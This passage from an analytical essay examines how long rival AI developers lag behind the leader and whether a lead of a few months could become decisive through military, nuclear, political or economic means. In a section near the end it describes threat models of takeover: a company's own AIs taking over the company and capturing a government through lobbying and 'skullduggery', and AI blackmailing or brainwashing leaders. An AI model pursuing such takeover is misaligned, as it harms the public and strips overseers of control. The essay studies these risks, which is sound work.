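The next table shows how long another company took to match each record. The waiting times are calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates up to May 2026, with Fable 5.2 added.

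| Record | Released | Score | First rival to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.3 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147.4 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 29 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 153.5 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 154.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
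| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | 155.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 157.7 | None by 28 May | Over 84 |
| Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 174 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | About 8 |

The later waits are mostly shorter, but that is weak evidence that followers are catching up faster. Companies also release models more often now, and when several rivals are close behind, the first to match a record may just be the one that released next. Some of the score differences are also too small to mean anything. Grok 4 beat o3 by less than 0.2 points, while Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5 runs from 146 to 158.

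Comparing only OpenAI and Anthropic avoids part of this problem. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched o3 about five and a half months after OpenAI released it, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched GPT-5 after 3.6 months. In February 2026, the two companies released models on the same day, and their scores were within a point of each other. Claude Opus 4.7 matched GPT-5.4 after six weeks, though OpenAI's Pro version still scored higher. By November, Anthropic was briefly ahead.

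Copying may have helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI, but copying alone can't put a follower ahead, so Anthropic's own research must have been faster than OpenAI's for at least part of that time. OpenAI also had the better models to work with for much of 2025 and still lost its lead, which is weak evidence against the idea that being ahead brings further advantages. The evidence is weak because AI sped up research so little in 2025 that there was hardly any advantage to compound.

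Google's case shows how much a lag can depend on release dates. Google held the record in February 2026, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 157 in early September, a level OpenAI had reached six months before. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon then scored 166. Google gave the model to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Its score tied that of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, so Google's lag had dropped from six months to six weeks. A nine-point gain takes almost eight months at the usual pace. Google's researchers can't have made that much progress in those few weeks, so they must have been working on the new model while the published scores showed Google falling behind.

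### Kokotajlo's expectation of a small lead

When Harms criticised AI 2027 for its single front-runner, Kokotajlo agreed that the race was closer than it had seemed, but still expected one company to lead by a couple of months within a few years. Kokotajlo's reason was regression to the mean. If the race was close because OpenAI had faltered, the gap would probably return to a more ordinary size.

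The public scores were still close in November 2026, but the few-year period in question has not ended. A two-month lead would also be hard to see in these data, because a single delayed release can hide one or make one appear where none exists.

The leader may also differ by field. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics at its launch, but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark covering eleven fields, but call it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). When AI speeds up AI research, a lead in coding and in running experiments matters more than a lead on a general index, so two companies could tie on the index while one of them gets considerably more help from its AI.

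### Open-weight and Chinese models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the strongest of these models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag as the time from the day a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to the day the weights of an open-weight model with the same score became public.

By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days in summer 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days that November. These four figures show no clear trend. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December, so it trailed the leading Chinese open-weight model by about three months.

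A Chinese company's lag can differ from the lag for open weights. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, 12 days before the weights came out. Measured from that date, Moonshot was 52 days behind.

A follower's lag grows by a day every day between its releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared. If a follower releases a model every three months and is two months behind on each release day, its lag reaches almost five months just before the next release and averages three and a half months.

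Epoch AI uses a daily average of this kind. It found that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The result depends on how strictly Epoch AI defines catching up. For its main figure, it counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark results. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the average lag is six months.

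The Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5.1 shows why this matters. It scored 149.94 in April 2026, and GPT-5 had scored 150.00 the previous August. Under the stricter rule, GLM-5.1 had not yet reached a level that OpenAI had reached eight months before. With 0.1 points more it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag could have been as short as 4.6 months, counting from Gemini 3 Pro. (These two lags are calculated from Epoch AI's scores.)

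In cybersecurity, open-weight models' lag behind closed models seems to have shortened. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer figure for October 2026, but this doesn't mean that the lag grew again. Barry compares October's best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with closed models from March and April, and GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, at most about four to five and a half months after those models.

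Different tests also give different estimates of how far behind a single model is. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well. The table includes results from *How far behind is open-source AI?* and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
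|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's cybersecurity tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The spread of more than three months is larger than any of the trends over time. The longest lag is on the simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such tests. If the result holds up, followers are further behind on long tasks, which make up most research, than on short questions.

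The lag of open-weight models has probably stayed between two and seven months, rising slightly by some measures and falling by others. A constant lag fits the data best, but a change of a month or two in either direction is also possible.

### What the chip shortage should have done

The Chinese figures are a better test of whether a shortage of chips makes a lag grow. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. They also report that quarterly additions worldwide have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock in both countries grew at that rate, China would have as many chips as the United States had about 2.2 years earlier. If research speed depended only on chips and nobody copied anything, the Chinese lag would settle at about 2.2 years. (This is a calculation, and a rough one, because companies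 in both countries can rent chips abroad.)

The measured lag is a fraction of that, so Chinese companies must be making up the difference through copying, good researchers or more efficient use of their chips. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute support this. Six and a half months after xAI released Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with roughly a ninetieth of the training compute, though Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative.

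The Chinese lag has not grown steadily despite a large chip shortage, contrary to the simplest version of the lengthening view. This is weaker evidence about a takeoff, because Chinese companies have mostly relied on human researchers so far, and chips will matter more when the researchers are AIs that run on them.

### Stronger models that nobody outside has seen

All these lags use the dates on which companies released their models, not the dates on which they finished them. The difference can be corrected for in principle:

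true lead = public lead + time the leader holds its model back − time the follower holds its model back

Suppose a follower appears to be three months behind, judging by public release dates. If the leader used its model internally for four months before release and the follower waited only one, the true lead is six months. If both waited equally long, the true lead is three months.

When a leading developer holds a model back for longer, the lag between its public release and a rival's gets shorter, even if the rival is no faster than before. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave only selected organisations access to it. In June it released Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class made safe for general use. Measuring a rival's lag from the release of Fable 5 rather than from Mythos Preview understates it by about two months.

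*Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes an outside group that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. The newsletter came out two days before Fable 5.2, so the group may have used that model or a stronger one. Later that month, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones.

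If the two companies' hidden models are about equally good, the companies are as close as their public scores suggest, but a follower that releases its best model immediately is further behind both than it appears. If one company's hidden model is much better than the other's, their tie on the index in November is weak evidence of who was ahead. Public data can't distinguish between these cases, which is the main reason to doubt that the lags are really constant or shrinking, as they appear to be.

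### Problems with the benchmarks

A benchmark can't show which of two models is better if both get nearly everything right. On one set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 99%, GPT-5.5 100% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 97%. Judged by that test alone, GLM-5.2 would be level with the best American models. Very hard benchmarks can't reliably rank old models, because those models get nearly everything wrong. *How far behind is open-source AI?* left out one model from early 2024 because a modern index ranked it above models that were clearly better at the time.

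Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to measure every past model with one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of its own era. But if the benchmarks change over time, a change in the measured lag may come from the new tests rather than the models.

Companies can also train their models to do well on popular tests, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares to teaching a student to pass the SAT. Zhipu rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI gave it a private test of rewriting existing programs in another programming language and found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on that test, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On a well-known public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75%,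 Opus 4.8 scored 87% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%.

Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so they may lag closed models by more than it estimates. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial with real office tasks in which the best closed models did well on clearly defined work such as data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with that.

### Measurements that would separate the three views

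A more direct test would compare how long two companies take to get from one level of capability to the next. The lead grows if the follower takes longer than the leader did and shrinks if it takes less time. OpenAI released GPT-5 113 days after o3, and Anthropic released its equivalents of those models 56 days apart. This difference could easily be luck, because it is based on release dates and only two models from each company. For a more reliable comparison, evaluators would need the dates when companies first used their models internally, a private test with long research tasks, and enough capability levels to average out the jumps between models.

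Even a good measurement of this kind would combine the follower's own research with what it copies. If a leader became harder to copy, the follower's copying could slow while its own research continued. 佘 (2026) writes in a Chinese opinion column, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, that Chinese models had more than two quiet months after American companies tightened their defences against distillation. Some people took this as proof that Chinese progress depended on copying. Kimi K3.1 Pro then came out with a shorter lag than its predecessor. This is some evidence against heavy dependence, but its developer, Moonshot, may have collected training data before the defences improved.

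The evidence would be clearer if a leader stopped selling its best models altogether, which Axios reports employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating. A follower that relies mainly on copying should then slow down within months, while one that does its own research should continue at nearly the same speed.

The most informative test of the view that leads will lengthen would be to measure how much the same AI speeds up research at two companies with different numbers of chips. Evaluators could compare each company's research pace before and after it got an AI of a given level. If the company with fewer chips gained much less, automation would be lowering its speed relative to the other company's, and its lag should start to grow even if it had been stable for years.

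Faster research would make some of these effects easier to see. In the copying-only model, a fivefold rise in the leader's growth rate nearly halves the lead, a change that even today's rough methods might detect. But a follower that works at half the leader's speed and copies nothing falls six months further behind each year at any pace of research, so evaluators would need about as long to notice the growing gap during a takeoff as they would now.

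## How large a lead would have to be to be decisive

Most leads measured so far are between a few weeks and seven months long. Whether a lead of that length could be enough to dominate everyone else depends on what the leader could do with better AI before its rivals had it too.

### A thirty-year lead at a faster pace

Kokotajlo conjectured that world domination would take a 30-year lead at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, which is equivalent to a lead of 0.3 to 3 years if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo kept this conjecture in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A three-month lead is slightly below this range, since it equals 30 years only if progress is 120 times as fast.

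The evidence for the 30-year figure is mostly military. In the original post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo pointed out that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that planes 30 years newer than their opponents could keep winning until they ran out of ammunition. Kokotajlo also used chess ratings, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Nobody got 30 years ahead of everyone else, because several great powers advanced together and restrained each other.

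In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner discusses the Gulf War. An American-led coalition with a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology fought Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. But the coalition was fighting only one country, while Kokotajlo's conjecture is about defeating all of them.

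A commenter on the 2019 post objected that a military advantage depends on its setting. The commenter argued that the German army of 1939 would have run out of petrol for its tanks in 1910, because it needed fuel, steel and trade that the world couldn't yet supply. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe first, or reorganised its economy within a year or two. The commenter also mentioned Afghanistan, where the United States failed politically even though most of the serious weapons there dated from a war that ended in 1989. Kokotajlo accepted this example but wasn't sure what it meant for AI.

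The supply problem applies to AI because a leader whose AI designed weapons 30 years ahead of their time would still have to build them in present-day factories. Even the 106-year gap at the end of the median AI 2027 path is only in AI research, so the leader's weapons might not have changed at all.

If the lead in ideas is what counts, as Kokotajlo allowed it might be, a lead can also fall short of the benchmark while progress is still accelerating. Kokotajlo's figure of 50 years for a six-month lead assumes a pace of 100 times normal throughout. If technology in general instead speeds up from 10 to 100 times its old pace over those six months, the leader makes only about 20 years' worth of discoveries that the follower lacks. (This calculation assumes exponential acceleration.)

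### How long the leader has

A follower three months behind an otherwise equal leader will have the leader's current AI in three months. The leader may have a better AI by then, but today's AI may be all the follower needs to defend itself.

The leader doesn't have to finish everything within those three months. Suppose it starts building a weapon as soon as its AI can design one, and needs W months. The follower gets the same AI L months later and then needs D months to build a defence. The leader has a weapon that nobody can stop for

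L + D − W

months. If the lead is three months and both the weapon and the defence take a year to build, the leader has three months to use it. If the defence takes only six months, it is ready three months before the weapon. But if the weapon is a piece of software that takes two weeks to write, and the follower needs a year to replace the equipment it attacks, the leader has more than 14 months. (These are made-up numbers.) A short lead is therefore most dangerous when the leader can use it for something quick to prepare and slow to counter.

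Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if AI progress gives one state an advantage faster than other states can adapt, the others go through periods of vulnerability. He said these periods are more likely in a fast takeoff, but slow bureaucracies could also cause them.

A follower might attack the leader's AI project rather than wait for it to succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states would disable a rival's AI project before it became a threat, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at OpenAI, argues that states would be more tempted to attack if the advantage would arrive suddenly. A state that expects to fall behind gradually has little to gain from an attack, but one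 that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage almost at once has a much stronger reason to strike first. A leader may therefore have less time than its lead suggests.

The leader could also try to gain time by slowing the follower down. In his 2025 discussion with Davidson, Kokotajlo expected even a company to do this, through cyberattacks or political manoeuvres. Davidson thought that the company's rivals might detect the cyberattacks, which would be plainly illegal, and that changing laws usually takes time.

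### What a leader could do in three months

The quickest uses of better AI need only computers and data that the leader already has. Winter-Levy gives the example of intelligence analysis. The United States probably holds more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can go through, and other states might not notice if AI suddenly made sense of them all. Cyberattacks can also be quick, though an attacker usually needs lasting access to the target's network and risks detection while inside. Pruet and colleagues add that an AI that plans more steps ahead than an opponent could set traps that look harmless until it is too late, for example in military logistics.

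Physical projects are much slower. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Such delays slow attackers, but they also hurt defenders. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. Before the last of the twelve planned submarines went on its first patrol, the science of detecting them would be 50 years past the level expected at the end of that submarine's service.

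AI could shorten construction times too. Kokotajlo estimated a 5% to 50% chance that superintelligent AIs in a data centre could design and build something like nanobots in under three months, by running experiments in perhaps thousands of laboratories at once. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%. Even by Kokotajlo's estimate, three months is probably too short.

The leader may also need other people's cooperation. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories can't do without. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse to deal with a leader six months ahead and wait to work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could hack ASML, buy it or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that ASML keeps its secrets on offline machines and in people's heads, and that replacing it would take many months.

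Armed forces also take time to adopt new technology. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared a military that can't absorb it to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

### Nuclear deterrence

A country with nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger one as long as some of its weapons would survive a first strike. Aschenbrenner, in an essay quoted by Amadori and colleagues, expects the leader's military advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), superintelligence must both overcome nuclear deterrents and produce an extremely rapid jump in military capability to give a state a decisive military advantage.

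Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think deterrence would probably survive. They describe three ways to overcome it: destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, disabling the networks that control them, and intercepting the missiles.

- Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where radar is almost useless, and one that escapes could carry as many as 200 warheads.
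- Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. If British submarine commanders conclude that an attack has destroyed their country, they open a letter from the prime minister that may order them to retaliate.
- Missile defences would have to track and hit hundreds of missiles, flying at 20 times the speed of sound, in under 30 minutes.

Defenders also have cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI. They can hide mobile launchers under netting, build decoys or drive faster. D in the formula above could therefore be short even for a country whose AI was years behind.

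The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar case in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that if one country built a perfect missile shield, its rivals could still smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities. He also argues that some limits apply to any intelligence. An AI can't predict the result of a general's private coin toss, and nobody can test a first strike in which a huge number of things have to go right. But he offers no rebuttal to the possibility that an AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

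Winter-Levy adds that having power doesn't guarantee that a country will use it or get what it wants. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union but didn't attack it. The United States later failed in Vietnam and against the Taliban despite having far better technology.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has so far been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles for a tenth of what the defender must spend to stop them. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, and a rival without such AI still pays $1 million per missile, the defender has the cost advantage. Satellites with radar and lasers could then search the oceans for submarines, underwater drones could follow them, and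 tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop the missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate and less powerful warheads might also reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which could make leaders more willing to use them.

Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. At the two rocket companies used as examples, research and administration account for about 50 to 70% of spending. Even if AI did all this work for free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of today's level. For a tenfold reduction, production would also have to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale thinks production costs could fall a lot, because much of the price of components covers design and testing, but a tenfold reduction overall still looks optimistic.

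Timing is a bigger problem for a leader with a short lead. Satellite networks and orbital interceptors would probably take years to build. An equal follower three months behind would get the same savings three months later, and could use them to build more missiles or interceptors of its own. Pimpale's argument is much stronger if the rival stays far behind for years, perhaps because it lacks chips.

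A short lead would be more dangerous if software alone were enough to make it decisive. A nuclear power already has warheads, so it might have a brief opportunity to strike if AI located all of a rival's launchers and submarines from existing data. The attacker's leaders would have to risk their own cities on a result they couldn't test. Many academics think even destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would be pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. But limiting the damage has long been a goal of American policy, and leaders who see a large difference between losing two cities and losing 20 might act on a less reliable result.

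Even if no such strike could succeed, the fear of one might start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that this fear could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Pimpale expects rivals to build more weapons and shorten their decision times well before anyone completes the satellites and interceptors.

### Could a company gain a decisive advantage?

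Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major state could pull ahead of others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. But Christiano didn't think a company could do the same. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, it would probably have to account for a large share of the world's spending, and would then be more like a coalition of states than a single project. A company that kept its technology to itself would earn less than competitors that sold theirs, so it would have less money for research.

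Kokotajlo had assumed that investors could support a secretive company for several years, but later thought this would be harder in a booming economy. The people rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be too poor to do so the next. Governments can avoid this problem by taxing the whole economy as it grows and putting the money into a secret project.

Kokotajlo's main answer was that small organisations often gain control of large ones. A company wouldn't have to fight the American government if it could use AI to take control of it through lobbying, activism and perhaps "some skullduggery". Kokotajlo usually imagined that the company's own AIs had already taken over the company.

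If a company could capture the government of a nuclear-armed country, it would need a much smaller advantage than it would to defeat every army in the world. It could do much of the work with software, and the government would already have nuclear weapons. But other nuclear powers could still resist, and officials who noticed the attempt could shut down the company's data centres.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

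A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, by producing nearly all of the world's output. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson considers two ways this could happen. The first is accelerating growth, which turns a constant lead in time into an ever larger difference in size. Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, so the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path and eventually double every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the larger economy 128 times the size of the smaller.

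By the same reasoning, a country with a three-month lead would need an economy that doubled about every two weeks to be 100 times as large as an otherwise identical rival. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible near the limits of technology, but he expects that soon after AI reaches human level, the stock of machines and factories will take about a year to double.

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so a leader would also need over half of world output, by itself or with allies, to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. If the leader cut off trade, it would temporarily lose output, because no country makes everything it needs.

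The hardest condition to meet is probably stopping other countries from copying the leader's technology. American companies would make a lot of money by using their AI in foreign factories, which would put the new robots in foreign countries. Davidson thinks only a large, well-coordinated government effort could prevent this, most likely with the United States and its allies acting as a bloc to extend today's chip controls. In RAND's economic model, hundredfold gaps between blocs typically take about a decade to open.

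The second route is to claim resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country could use a temporary lead to claim much of the rest and stay dominant after others caught up technologically. If countries could claim resources only in proportion to their economies, these claims would make an existing advantage permanent but wouldn't create one. Davidson was unsure whether the first country to arrive could take much more than a proportional share.

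Davidson also considered whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it started with $1 trillion of machines and factories and had nine months before rivals caught up, it would have to double that stock every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion held by everyone else. With three months, it would have to double the stock about every ten days. Davidson later came to see such growth as more plausible, but would still bet against a company achieving it.

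Winter-Levy objected that economic size doesn't overcome nuclear deterrence. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either. Davidson admitted overlooking this. But a country that controlled almost everything in space would largely determine the long-run future, even if a few nuclear powers on Earth stayed independent, and it might eventually have the technology to disarm them. Both replies depend on the leader having already stayed ahead long enough to build that economy.
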